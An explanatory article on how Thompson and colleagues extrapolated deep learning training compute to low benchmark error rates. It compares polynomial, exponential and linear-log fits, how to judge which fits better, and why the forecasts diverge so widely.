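# Extrapolating Deep Learning Compute to Low Benchmark Error: Polynomial and Exponential Fits

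## What is being predicted when error is extrapolated against compute?

Deep learning trains large neural networks on data. Through the 2010s, its error rates on standard tests fell while the computing power used for training rose, and some researchers have tried to use both trends to make forecasts. They collect the error rates of published models and the computation used to train each, fit a curve, and extend it to error rates that no model has reached. The best-known attempt is *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, based mainly at MIT. The group published an expanded version in 2022.

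In the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to train a model to 1% error on ImageNet, a test in which a model has to name the object in a photograph. The best model at the time got 9% of the images wrong. A polynomial curve gives about 10^33 arithmetic operations and an exponential curve gives about 10^92, although Thompson and colleagues describe the two as having "roughly equivalent statistical fits" to the existing data. For scale, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, listed the largest known training run in mid-2026 as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The polynomial estimate is about two million times that, and the exponential estimate is too large to compare usefully with real machines.

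### Error, compute and a fitted line

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, so that anyone can score a model and compare it with others. The error rate, E, is the share of items the model gets wrong. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of its 1,000 classes, so an error of 9% means 4,500 misclassified images, and 1% would mean 500. These are top-1 errors, where only the model's first guess counts. Older results often use top-5 error, which is lower because the right label can be any of the model's five best guesses.

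In this literature, "performance" usually means 1/E, where E is the error rate, so cutting the error from 9% to 1% is a ninefold improvement, even though accuracy only rises from 91% to 99%.

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications of the kind computers do on decimal numbers, that go into training a model. It leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. Most authors don't publish the figure, so Thompson and colleagues reconstructed it in two ways:

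- **Network operations** count the arithmetic itself. Take the operations in one pass through the network, multiply by the number of passes in an epoch (one run through the training data) and by the number of epochs, then add up pre-training, training and fine-tuning.
- **Hardware burden** counts what the machines could have done: the number of processors, times their speed, times the running time.

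The second measure is easy to calculate. An NVIDIA 1080 Ti graphics card can do about 10,600 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so eight of them running for ten days count as roughly 7 × 10^19 FLOP. This measure is also rougher, because chips seldom run at full speed and the hours they spend waiting for data count the same as the hours spent computing.

Compute totals differ between models by many factors of ten, so researchers plot them on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor. When error and compute are both plotted this way, the ImageNet models lie roughly along a straight line. A straight line on these axes means that compute grows as a fixed power of 1/E, which is the polynomial curve. The exponential curve, in which compute eventually grows much faster as 1/E rises, is straight only on different axes.

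Most of the fits use ordinary least squares, which picks the slope and intercept that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variance in the data that the line explains. It is 1 if every point is on the line and 0 if the line does no better than a flat average. For the 80 ImageNet models with a figure for network operations, the polynomial fit has an R² of 0.71. The remaining 29% of the variance comes from other differences between the models, including their design and training data, and from errors in the compute estimates.

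R² measures how well a line fits only where there are data points. Interpolation estimates a value between known points, where the data on both sides keeps the predictions of any reasonable curve close together. Extrapolation estimates a value beyond the last point, where the result depends on the shape of the curve. The 1% target on ImageNet is an extreme extrapolation. No model in the data had an error below 9%, and even the polynomial curve predicts that 1% would take about ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute than 9%.

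### How the study gathered its data

Neil Thompson, the lead author, told Synced (2020) that he began the work after hearing talks in which big companies with enormous computing resources said that even they were running short. The group tried to find out how general the problem was by reviewing published papers. The 2020 version drew on 1,058 papers in five areas of application, and the 2022 version on about 1,527 in nine, including image classification, speech recognition and pose estimation.

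The authors searched a preprint archive for the names of tasks and benchmarks, went through the papers by hand, and checked the scores against public leaderboards. Where a paper named the processor but not its speed, they looked the speed up. They used only benchmarks with exact right and wrong answers so that error rates would be precise, which excluded generative models of language and audio. The fits therefore don't directly cover systems like GPT-3, which already existed when the paper's first version came out.

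Most of the papers could not be used to relate error to compute. The 1,527 papers yielded 785 models with a benchmark score. Thompson and colleagues could work out the hardware burden for 114 of those and the network operations for 91, with 11 models in both groups. So only 194 models, about one in four, have a compute figure, and more than half of them are ImageNet models. For CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, they had 71 models and no usable compute figures. The models with compute figures may not resemble the rest, because teams that publish their hardware and training times may differ from teams that don't.

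The ImageNet fit against hardware burden uses 104 models, but only 36 ImageNet papers gave enough detail to compute hardware burden directly. The authors estimated the rest from network operations, using a conversion line (R² of 0.84) fitted to the 11 models that had both measures. They applied the same conversion to object detection, where no model had both. This matters because the 2022 projections follow from the hardware-burden fits. Setting error to 1% in the ImageNet equation for hardware burden gives 10^33, and about two thirds of the points behind that equation are converted estimates.

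The two versions also measure compute differently. The 2020 paper's main ImageNet fit used the computation in a single pass through the network, which ignores the length of training. That fit covered 51 models and had an R² of 0.43. The 2022 version counted operations over the whole of training, which gave a much tighter relationship.

Each data point is a different model, usually built by a different team with the ideas of its year, so the fitted line combines the effects of scale and innovation. A within-model study isolates the effect of scale by training one type of network at many sizes. Thompson and colleagues consider their across-field design a strength because it captures innovations that an experiment on one architecture would miss. When they added the year to the ImageNet regression, three years of better algorithms were worth about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. The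 10^33 figure therefore estimates the compute needed if error keeps falling with compute at the average rate so far, with new ideas arriving along the way, rather than the compute needed to reach the same error by enlarging the best model of 2022.

### Four benchmarks and their targets

Six benchmarks had enough compute data to analyse. Two were in machine translation, where compute varied too little between models to estimate a slope reliably. The projections cover the other four, with two target error rates for each.

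| Benchmark | Task | Lowest error, 2022 | Targets | Models in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Name the main object in a photograph, from 1,000 classes | 9.0% | 5%, 1% | 104 |
| MS COCO | Find every object in an everyday scene, box it and label it | 38.7% | 30%, 10% | 20 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answer questions about passages from Wikipedia | 9.4% | 2%, 1% | 12 |
| CoNLL 2003 | Pick out names of people, places and organisations in news text | 5.4% | 2%, 1% | 12 |

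The table's "error" is measured differently across benchmarks. On ImageNet it is the share of images the model gets wrong, and on SQuAD the share of answers that don't exactly match an accepted one. On MS COCO and CoNLL, it is one minus a score. MS COCO uses average precision, which scores how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. CoNLL uses the F1 score, which combines how many of the names the model identifies are correct with how many of the real names it identifies. The COCO error is given as 38.7%, but the best model in the paper's own data scored 63.3, which would make the error 36.7%.

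The targets require very different amounts of improvement. Reaching the COCO target means cutting error about fourfold, from 38.7% to 10%, while the 1% targets on ImageNet and SQuAD mean cutting it about ninefold. The SQuAD target is also far below the human error rate of about 18%, measured by exact matches. The best model of 2022 already made roughly half as many errors as people did. The data are weakest for CoNLL, where compute explains only 43% of the variance and the authors call the result preliminary.

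### What the projections are for

Thompson and colleagues concluded in 2020, and maintained in 2022, that progress along current lines is becoming "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". They illustrated this by converting compute into dollars and carbon emissions. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), an article by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues for a general engineering audience, estimates that a model with 5% error on ImageNet would cost $100 billion and produce as much carbon dioxide as New York City emits in a month.

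In both versions of the paper, Thompson and colleagues say they do not expect the projected totals to be reached, because the costs would be prohibitive and because so many people are working on efficiency. In the 2021 article, they ask whether it is reasonable to extrapolate so far and answer "Yes and no." They write that it would be unreasonable if they assumed researchers would follow the trajectory to the end, but they assume that researchers will either find more efficient methods or give up on the problem and let progress languish. *The computational limits of deep learning*, a summary from the lead author's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, describes two alternatives, which are to make improvements within deep learning that need less compute or to move to other kinds of machine learning.

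What the curves predict, then, is a price on a condition: if the field keeps trading compute for accuracy on the terms it has had so far, this error rate will cost this much. They don't predict that anyone will reach the error rate, or when. (The 2021 article does include a separate chart of error against calendar year, in which recent gains, extended forward, would bring the best ImageNet error to 5% by 2025. That is a different extrapolation, with no compute in it.)

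The paper uses the extrapolated compute to measure the efficiency gains needed. In the 2022 version, the polynomial curve implies that 5% error on ImageNet takes 567 times as much compute as the 9% already achieved. Better chips, better algorithms and other improvements would together have to supply a factor of at least 567 to make the target affordable. The same calculation in 2020 gave a factor of about 100,000, a large difference for a target so close to the data. The earlier factor was higher partly because the best error was then 11.5% and partly because the fitted line was less favourable.

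A conditional forecast of this kind is hard to test. If someone reached 5% error with far less compute than the curve implies, that could fairly be counted as the efficiency gain the paper was calling for. But the across-field line already includes a decade of innovation, so the result would still show that either innovation had sped up or the curve was wrong.

Both curves support the claim that the trend is unsustainable. Even on the polynomial curve, reaching 1% error on ImageNet would cost about 10^16 dollars, roughly a hundred times the yearly output of the world economy. But the curves lead to very different conclusions about the efficiency gains needed. On the polynomial curve, 1% error takes about 10^10 times as much compute as 9%, a gap that decades of better hardware and algorithms might conceivably close. On the exponential curve, it takes about 10^68 times as much. If the exponential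 curve is right, making current methods more efficient won't be enough, and reaching 1% will require a different relationship between error and compute.

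## What do "polynomial" and "exponential" mean here?

To fit a curve to error and compute, a researcher first chooses a functional form, the type of equation that links the two. The data then determine only the constants. The three forms that matter for these forecasts are all straight lines when one axis shows the logarithm of compute, but they differ in what the other axis shows.

| Form | As a straight line | Solved for compute |
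|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | log(1/E) = a + b log C | C = 10^(−a/b) × (1/E)^(1/b) |
| Exponential | 1/E = a + b log C | C = 10^((1/E − a)/b) |
| Linear-log | E = a − b log C | C = 10^((a − E)/b) |

E is the error rate as a fraction, so 9% is 0.09, and C is the training compute. Logarithms are base 10, so log C goes up by one whenever compute rises tenfold. The intercept a and the slope b take different values in each row, and b is always positive.

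### How the three forms behave

Solving the polynomial form for compute gives log C = (log(1/E) − a)/b. Raising 10 to the power of each side shows that C is proportional to (1/E)^(1/b). The power 1/b is the scaling exponent. For ImageNet, the hardware-burden fit that Thompson and colleagues published in 2022 is log(1/E) = −1.111 + 0.093 log C, so the scaling exponent is 1/0.093, or about 10.8. Halving the error therefore multiplies compute by 2^10.8, or about 1,800, whether the error falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

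In the exponential form, 1/E is in the exponent, so each extra unit of 1/E multiplies compute by the same factor. Halving error from 20% to 10% raises 1/E by 5 units, from 5 to 10, while halving it from 2% to 1% raises 1/E by 50 units, from 50 to 100. The second halving therefore increases compute by ten times as many orders of magnitude as the first.

With the linear-log form, by contrast, each halving of error takes a smaller factor of compute than the last. Removing one percentage point of error always requires multiplying compute by the same factor, and halving error from 2% to 1% removes only one point. Error reaches zero at a finite compute, C = 10^(a/b), and the equation gives impossible negative error rates beyond that, so the form can only describe a limited range.

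An invented example shows how slowly the three separate. Suppose a model has 20% error, and a model with ten times the compute has 16%. All three forms can pass exactly through both points. Extending them gives these error rates:

| Compute, relative to the first model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-log | 20% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Polynomial | 20% | 16% | 12.8% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
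| Exponential | 20% | 16% | 13.3% | 11.4% | 10% | 8.9% |

At 100 times the compute, the predictions are within 1.3 percentage points of each other. At 100,000 times, one curve has reached zero error while another is still near 9%. The example is fairly realistic, since its polynomial curve has a scaling exponent of 10.3, close to the 10.8 for ImageNet.

### The study uses "exponential" for two different forms

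Thompson and colleagues use "exponential" for both the exponential form and the linear-log form. The linear-log form appears in their ImageNet regressions on the number of operations the network performs. The 2020 version gives E = 0.31 − 0.06 log C, where C is the computation in one pass through the network. The 2022 version gives E = 0.231 − 0.033 log C, where C is the computation in the whole of training. In both, C is a multiple of the figure for AlexNet, the network that started the field's turn to deep learning by winning the 2012 ImageNet competition. In the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues describe their equation as one where "computation scales exponentially with performance".

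Taken literally, the 2022 equation gives zero error at 10 million times AlexNet's compute, and 1% error at about 5 million times. The polynomial fit to the same 80 models puts 1% error at about 10^17 times AlexNet's compute. So the equation labelled exponential requires about ten orders of magnitude less compute to reach 1% error than the polynomial does. But the study's exponential projections require far more compute than its polynomial ones, so they must come from a different equation.

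The 2020 version's supplement has a table of exponential fits to hardware burden with a column headed "Error rate", but the published numbers suggest that the outcome is 1/E. For ImageNet, the constant is −4.15 and the slope is 0.87. The same paper puts the best model of the time at about 10^14 gigaflops (billions of operations), and −4.15 + 0.87 × 14 is about 8. If 1/E is 8, the error rate is about 12.5%, which is close to that model's actual error of 11.5%. If the outcome were the error rate, the positive slope would mean that models make more mistakes as they get more compute. If it were accuracy, the fit would give 8% for a model that got 88.5% of the images right.

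The projections are consistent with this reading. Setting 1/E to 100, for 1% error, gives 10^119.7 gigaflops, close to the 2020 paper's projection of 10^120. For SQuAD, the question-answering benchmark, the constant is −19.80 and the slope is 2.99, which gives 10^23.3 gigaflops for 2% error and 10^40.1 for 1%. The published figures are 10^23 and 10^40. The neighbouring table of polynomial fits is headed "1 / Error rate", yet its slopes are all negative, as they would be if the outcome were the logarithm of the error rate. The two headings appear to be swapped.

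The 2022 projections follow the same pattern. For ImageNet, the exponential column lists 10^24 operations at 9% error, 10^30 at 5% and 10^92 at 1%. Both steps cut the error by four percentage points, so a linear-log curve would add the same number of orders of magnitude each time, but the published steps are 6 and 62. In 1/E, the steps are about 9 and 80 units, which matches the published figures as closely as exponents rounded to whole numbers allow. SQuAD shows the pattern more clearly. Its projected compute rises by 0.74 orders of magnitude per unit of 1/E, both from 9.4% error to 2% and from 2% to 1%, so the logarithm of compute for the three projections lies on a straight line in 1/E.

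Because of this mix-up, the study's own comparison of the two forms isn't evidence for or against the curve that produced the 10^92 figure. Thompson and colleagues report that the exponential form explains less of the variation in the network-operations data than the polynomial does, but the exponential form in that comparison is a linear-log curve.

### Why one word covers both

Whether compute grows exponentially with performance depends on how performance is measured. Under the linear-log form, compute grows exponentially with accuracy, because each fixed gain in accuracy multiplies the compute required by a fixed factor. If performance is measured as 1/E, compute grows exponentially under the exponential form instead.

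A companion paper by the same lead author, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), uses "exponential" in the linear-log sense. It reports that steady gains in computer chess, computer Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration all took exponentially more computing power. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. In weather forecasting, the average error of three-day temperature forecasts, in degrees Fahrenheit, followed the line 5.00 − 0.33 log C, where C is the power of the forecasters' computers.

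A straight line suits Elo ratings, which have no upper limit, better than forecast errors, which can't go below zero. The error for three-day forecasts was 3.0 degrees in 2017, so the line reaches zero after nine more tenfold increases in computing power. A perfect forecast is hard to believe because, as Thompson and colleagues note, small differences in the starting conditions can lead to large differences in the weather.

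The 2022 deep learning study cites the weather result in a warning that better performance might need exponential increases in compute. Performance there means one divided by the size of the prediction error. By that definition, the weather line isn't exponential. As performance rises without limit, the compute the line implies levels off at a finite amount, so it eventually requires less compute than any polynomial.

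### One family of curves

The three forms are special cases of a single equation with one extra constant, λ (lambda):

(E^λ − 1)/λ = a − b log C

When λ is 1, the left side is E − 1, and moving the 1 across gives the linear-log form. When λ is −1, the left side is 1 − 1/E, and rearranging gives the exponential form. The polynomial form is the limit as λ approaches 0. E^0 is 1 whatever the error, so E^λ can't be used on its own when λ is 0. Subtracting 1 and dividing by λ fixes this, because the left side then approaches the natural logarithm of E as λ approaches 0. For example, with an error of 9% and λ at 0.01, the left side is −2.38, and the natural logarithm of 0.09 is −2.41. Statisticians call this rescaling the Box–Cox transformation and often use it to choose the scale on which to fit a line.

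Differentiating the equation shows that the number of orders of magnitude of compute needed to remove a small, fixed amount of error is proportional to E^(λ − 1). In the linear-log form, this number is the same at every error rate. In the polynomial form, it is proportional to 1/E, so removing a tenth of a percentage point takes ten times as many orders of magnitude at 1% error as at 10%. In the exponential form, it is proportional to 1/E², so the same improvement takes a hundred times as many at 1% as at 10%.

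Error reaches zero at some finite amount of compute if λ is above 0, but no amount of compute is enough if λ is 0 or below.

Nothing restricts λ to 1, 0 or −1. At −0.5, for example, the straight line is in one over the square root of the error rate, which is an unfamiliar quantity but a perfectly usable one. In the invented example above, with every curve still passing through 20% and 16%, the compute needed for 1% error changes with λ as follows:

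| λ | Form | Compute for 1% error, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear-log | about 10^5 |
| 0.5 | (no common name) | about 10^7 |
| 0 | Polynomial | about 10^13 |
| −0.5 | (no common name) | about 10^29 |
| −1 | Exponential | about 10^76 |

Choosing a functional form therefore means choosing λ, even if the researcher never writes it down. The polynomial and exponential columns in the study are two points on a continuous scale, and the values between them are equally legitimate candidates. There is also no mathematical reason to stop at −1, since a λ of −2 would make low error rates require even more compute. The value −1 stands out mainly because this literature measures performance as 1/E.

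### What the names suggest elsewhere

In other work on deep learning, "exponential scaling" can be desirable. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for error that falls exponentially as the training set grows. The relationship is E = A × 10^(−kD), where D is the number of training examples and A and k are constants. Each halving of the error then takes the same number of additional examples, whereas under a power law it takes the same multiple of the examples already used. This curve lies outside the λ family because the straight line is against D rather than its logarithm.

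Sorscher and colleagues obtained this kind of scaling by pruning, which means ranking the training examples by difficulty and discarding the redundant ones. In their theory for the perceptron, a one-layer classifier, error falls in proportion to 1/D when examples are chosen at random. With pruning, error can fall exponentially or faster if the share of examples discarded rises with the size of the original dataset. If the share stays fixed, error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the power law. Error also fell faster than a power law in their experiments on image classifiers, including some trained on ImageNet. But D counts only the examples left after pruning, so the curve leaves out the work of collecting and ranking the discarded ones.

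Sorscher and colleagues estimate that under an ordinary power law, cutting error from 3% to 2% might take ten times more data, compute or energy. The polynomial fit for ImageNet has a scaling exponent of 10.8, so under that fit the same step takes about 80 times the compute.

Papers on scaling also tend to write error as a falling power of the resource and report the exponent b, whereas Thompson and colleagues report its reciprocal, 1/b. For example, Sorscher and colleagues cite a language model whose loss (a measure of prediction error) falls with the amount of training data to the power 0.095. Solving for data gives a power of about 10.5. A small b therefore indicates the same slow progress as a large 1/b.

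"Polynomial" can mislead in the opposite direction, because it sounds mild. Computer scientists conventionally treat an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, and as impractical if the time grows exponentially. The convention works well partly because the powers in practical algorithms are usually small, such as 2 or 3. The scaling exponents in the 2022 hardware-burden fits are much larger:

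| Benchmark | Scaling exponent | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 10.5 | about 1,400 times |
| ImageNet | 10.8 | about 1,800 times |
| MS COCO | 16.0 | about 65,000 times |
| CoNLL 2003 | 37.2 | about 160 billion times |

With a power of 3, halving the error would take only eight times the compute. An exponential curve always overtakes a polynomial one if the error gets low enough, but at any given target the constants matter as much as the form. For example, Thompson and colleagues project from their polynomial curve that 1% error on CoNLL, the name-recognition benchmark, would take 10^50 operations, ten times the 10^49 that their exponential curve gives for 10% error on MS COCO.

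## Why do such different curves fit the same data?

The polynomial and exponential curves fit existing models about equally well, but their compute forecasts for 1% error on ImageNet differ by 59 orders of magnitude. Published models cover a narrow range of error rates, and within that range the gap between the curves is no larger than the scatter of the models around them.

### The published fits

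In the 2020 version of their study, Thompson and colleagues published both fits for hardware burden on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models | R², polynomial | R², exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| MS COCO | 33 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 13 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| English–French translation | 13 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The exponential has the higher R² on two benchmarks and the polynomial on three. The difference is larger than 0.03 only on SQuAD. Both forms have two constants, so neither is more flexible.

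The 2022 version has much more data but compares the polynomial and exponential fits less fully. For hardware burden, Thompson and colleagues write that polynomial models explain the data best and that exponential ones are also plausible, but they give no R² for the exponential fits. For network operations, with 80 ImageNet models, the alternative to the polynomial is actually a linear-log form, which has an R² of 0.62 against the polynomial's 0.71. The table above therefore has the only published R² values for the true exponential form, and its ImageNet row uses 13 models.

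### Why the R² values can't be compared directly

The polynomial fit predicts log E, the exponential fit predicts 1/E, and the linear-log fit predicts E, so each R² is the share of variance explained in a different quantity.

The choice of scale also changes which models most affect the fit. If three models have errors of 40%, 20% and 10%, the gap between the first two is twice the gap between the last two in E, equal to it in log E, and half of it in 1/E, where the values are 2.5, 5 and 10. A high R² therefore mostly means that the line predicts the best models well if the scale is 1/E, or the worst models well if the scale is E.

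A fairer comparison uses the likelihood, which is the probability density that a fitted curve gives to the errors actually observed, with all the densities expressed per unit of E. Suppose the residuals of each fit (the distances between the points and the line) follow a normal distribution on the fit's own scale. Converting a density from log E or 1/E back to E means multiplying it by the rate at which the transformed scale changes with E. That rate is 1/(2.303 E) for base-10 logarithms and 1/E² for reciprocals. Over a whole dataset, these factors depend only on the geometric mean of the error rates, G. If s is the residual standard error on the fit's own scale, the comparable spreads are:

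- **Linear-log:** s
- **Polynomial:** 2.303 × G × s
- **Exponential:** G² × s

The fit with the smallest spread has the highest likelihood. For n models, two fits differ in log-likelihood by n times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their spreads. Each unit of difference makes the data about 2.7 times as probable under the fit with the smaller spread. Statisticians use the same correction to choose λ in the Box–Cox family.

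Thompson and colleagues publish s but not G. However, the standard errors of a fit's slope and intercept show roughly where the compute data are centred, and the line then gives the typical error there. This is enough for an approximate comparison in three cases:

| Data | Models | G | Spread, polynomial | Spread, rival form | Log-likelihood lead of the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, hardware burden, 2020 | 13 | about 20% | about 5 points | about 5 points (exponential) | about 0 |
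| SQuAD, hardware burden, 2020 | 16 | about 14.5% | 3.7 points | 4.4 points (exponential) | about 3 |
| ImageNet, network operations, 2022 | 80 | about 17.4% | 2.0 points | 2.5 points (linear-log) | about 16 |

On ImageNet, where the exponential had a small lead in R², the two forms tie. On SQuAD, where the exponential had its clearest lead, the data are about 16 times as probable under the polynomial, although rounding in the published figures could bring that ratio close to 1. For the other three benchmarks, the published residual errors of the polynomial fits are only 0.02 or 0.04, so rounding alone could outweigh any difference between the forms.

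The lead of 16 in log-likelihood over the linear-log form overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the 80 models as independent, and models that share designs and training methods are not. If they were independent, the data would be about nine million times as probable under the better-fitting form. If they carry only as much information as 20 independent models, the lead shrinks to 4, and the ratio falls to about 55 to 1.

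The likelihood also depends on how each fit assumes the data scatter, not only on the shape of the curve. The polynomial fit assumes that models' error rates deviate from the curve by a typical percentage of the error rate, while the linear-log fit assumes a typical number of percentage points. If weak models scatter more widely in percentage points than strong ones, the polynomial gains an advantage unrelated to the curve's shape. One remedy is to fit every curve to the original error rates by non-linear least squares. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) notes that this is necessary to minimize the squared error in the original units, but that normally distributed residuals are questionable there too, because an error rate can't be negative.

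### How close the curves are inside the data

Suppose all three curves pass through 24% error at the low end of the compute range and 9% at the high end. These are realistic values for ImageNet, where the polynomial fit gives about 24% at AlexNet's compute and the best model of 2022 had 9%. Each form is a straight line on its own scale, so halfway along the logarithmic compute axis it predicts the average of the two endpoints on that scale:

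| Form | Type of average | Error at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Harmonic mean | 13.1% |
| Polynomial | Geometric mean | 14.7% |
| Linear-log | Arithmetic mean | 16.5% |

Neighbouring curves differ by about 12% in error at the midpoint, or 0.05 in log E, and by less everywhere else. In the 2022 fits, the residual standard error for ImageNet is 0.051 for network operations and 0.062 for hardware burden. The polynomial predicts 14.7% error at the midpoint, so a model that differs from it by a typical residual would have an error of about 13.1% or 16.5%, which are roughly the values the other two curves predict.

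Real fits are even harder to tell apart because the curves don't have to meet at the ends. Least squares can shift and tilt each one to follow the points as closely as possible. If the true curve were the polynomial and the models were spread evenly along the range, the best exponential curve would typically differ from it by only about 0.016 in log E, or 4% in E. This difference would raise an apparent scatter of 0.05 to about 0.053.

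At that rate, one would need about 60 independent models to expect the data to be 20 times as probable under the true curve as under the false one. The 13 ImageNet models of 2020 had a scatter of 0.11, which would raise the number needed to about 270.

The calculation also implies that, with 80 models, the difference in shape should give the polynomial a lead of about 4 over the linear-log form. Its actual lead in the 2022 data is about 16, so most of it probably comes from the assumption about scatter, or from a few models with unusually high or low error.

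### What would separate them

A wider range of error helps most. If r is the error at one end of the range divided by the error at the other, neighbouring curves that share both endpoints differ at the midpoint by a factor of

(√r + 1/√r)/2

For a fall from 24% to 9%, r is 2.67 and the factor is 1.12. The curves would differ by 25% if the data reached 6%, and by 59% if it reached 3%, far more than the present scatter. The range is much narrower on MS COCO. An early deep learning system had an error of 65.1%, and Thompson and colleagues put the best 2022 system at 38.7%, so the curves differ by only about 3%. Adding older models with higher error would also widen the range, but those models used older methods, and a change of method could bend the curve.

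Less scatter would also help. When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to the polynomial fit for ImageNet, the residual standard error fell from 0.051 to 0.040. At the lower error, the example above would need about 40 models instead of 60. They didn't add the year to the linear-log fit, so we can't tell from their results whether the polynomial would keep its advantage if both fits were adjusted.

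The models' positions along the compute axis also matter. Models at the extremes determine the slope of the line, but a forecaster can detect the bend only by comparing them with models in the middle. With a quarter of the models at each end and half in the middle, fewer than 30 would reveal the bend as well as 60 evenly spaced ones.

Published models don't follow any such plan. The standard errors in the 2022 network-operations fit imply that compute has a standard deviation of about one order of magnitude. Under the polynomial fit, the fall from 24% to 9% spans about five orders of magnitude, and models spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The published models are more tightly bunched, so 60 is probably too optimistic for ImageNet.

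### How averaging can hide a curve's shape

A benchmark's error rate is an average over thousands of items, and an average can follow a different curve from the items in it.

In the simplest case, repeated sampling, a language model attempts a problem k times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. If p is 1%, the model fails 37% of the time with 100 attempts and 0.004% of the time with 1,000.

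Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using 128 mathematics problems attempted by Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They tracked the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate when failures are rare. It fell exponentially with the number of attempts on each problem, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate across problems followed a power law.

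The hardest problems cause the difference. After many attempts, the model has solved the easy problems, and nearly all the remaining failures come from a few problems with a tiny chance of success. For example, if the success rate per attempt, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). For large k this is a power law with an exponent of 1, even though no individual problem follows one. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near p = 0.

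These experiments vary the number of attempts by a trained model, so they don't directly measure the effect of training compute, but the same mathematics applies to any resource. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives a short proof for errors that shrink during training. Suppose each part of the error falls as e^(−kt), where t is the amount of training and the rate k varies from part to part according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers. The average error then falls as (1 + ct)^(−α), where c and α are the scale and shape of the distribution. For large t, this is a power law with exponent α.

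Novikov describes three mechanisms that produce the same power-law shape: learners with different rates, situations that occur with different frequencies, and components of the error that shrink at different speeds. The difference between a power law and a single exponential decline shows up only after long training and over a wide range of measurements. Novikov concludes that the mechanism is practically impossible to infer from the observed curve.

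Psychologists ran into this problem with the "law of practice", which describes how people's response times shorten as they practise a task. Early work favoured a power law. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2023) attributes that result to averaging over participants, because an exponential law describes the individuals better. The paper's tests used methods that limit such artefacts, and the results for most types of task supported an exponential law with an initial delay.

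In all these cases, as in the work on pruned training data, "exponential" describes a fast decline in error. Under the exponential form in the compute forecasts, error falls more slowly than under any power law, but averaging can produce that form as well. Suppose a model's error on each test item falls exponentially with compute, and the items differ greatly in how much compute they need. Each tenfold increase in compute then roughly clears one more group of items. In the earlier invented example, where a tenfold increase cuts error from 20% to 16%, the three forms correspond to these group sizes, in percentage points of error:

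| Form of the average | 1st tenfold increase | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-log | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Polynomial | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Exponential | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

On this account, choosing between the polynomial and the exponential means making a claim about how many extremely hard items the benchmark contains. Models that still fail all the hardest items provide little evidence about how hard those items are.

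Results for individual problems could provide more information than averages. Schaeffer and colleagues tested two ways of estimating a power law's exponent on synthetic data, where they knew the true value. One fits a straight line to the averages. The other first estimates how success rates vary across problems, then calculates the average from that. The second method had about a tenth of the relative error, but it won't work on the compute studies' data, which include only one average per model.

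### Does the best-fitting curve also extrapolate best?

Researchers have often compared formulas for learning curves, usually with training set size instead of compute on the horizontal axis. Viering and Loog's review lists 14 formulas and finds that none fits best in every case.

Several studies in the review favour a power law. Frey and Fisher found that it fitted best on 12 of 14 datasets for decision trees, which are models that classify data through a series of tests. But Singh tested a range of algorithms on four datasets and found that the linear-log form fitted best. In another study of decision trees, at least one formula fitted well on 86 of 121 datasets. Of those 86, an exponential decline towards a constant had the lowest error on 64, and a power law with a constant on 13.

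These last two results show why a good fit is weak evidence for a forecast. The study of 121 datasets tested the formulas only on the points used to fit them. Singh had reservations about the linear-log result because the fit concentrates on the early part of the curve. Viering and Loog also call the linear-log form suspect because its predictions eventually exceed the limits of any bounded performance measure. When Gu and colleagues tested extrapolation with decision trees and logistic regression on larger datasets, a power law with an added constant did best overall.

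The formula in the review closest to the exponential form is c − a/log n, where n is the number of training examples. If c is a perfect score of 1, the error E is a/log n, so 1/E is a straight line against log n. In the review's table of formulas, only Kolachina and colleagues tried it. They compared several forms in 30 machine translation settings and preferred the power law. This is some evidence against the exponential form, but it concerns translation scores and amounts of data, and the exponential form has had far fewer tests than the alternatives.

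More flexible formulas don't show which curve is right. In what Viering and Loog call probably the most extensive study of the subject, power laws often fitted well but were not necessarily better than the alternatives. On larger datasets, four formulas with four constants each often performed equally well. Two of them outperformed the four-constant power law, but only when the researchers fitted the formulas to enough of the curve.

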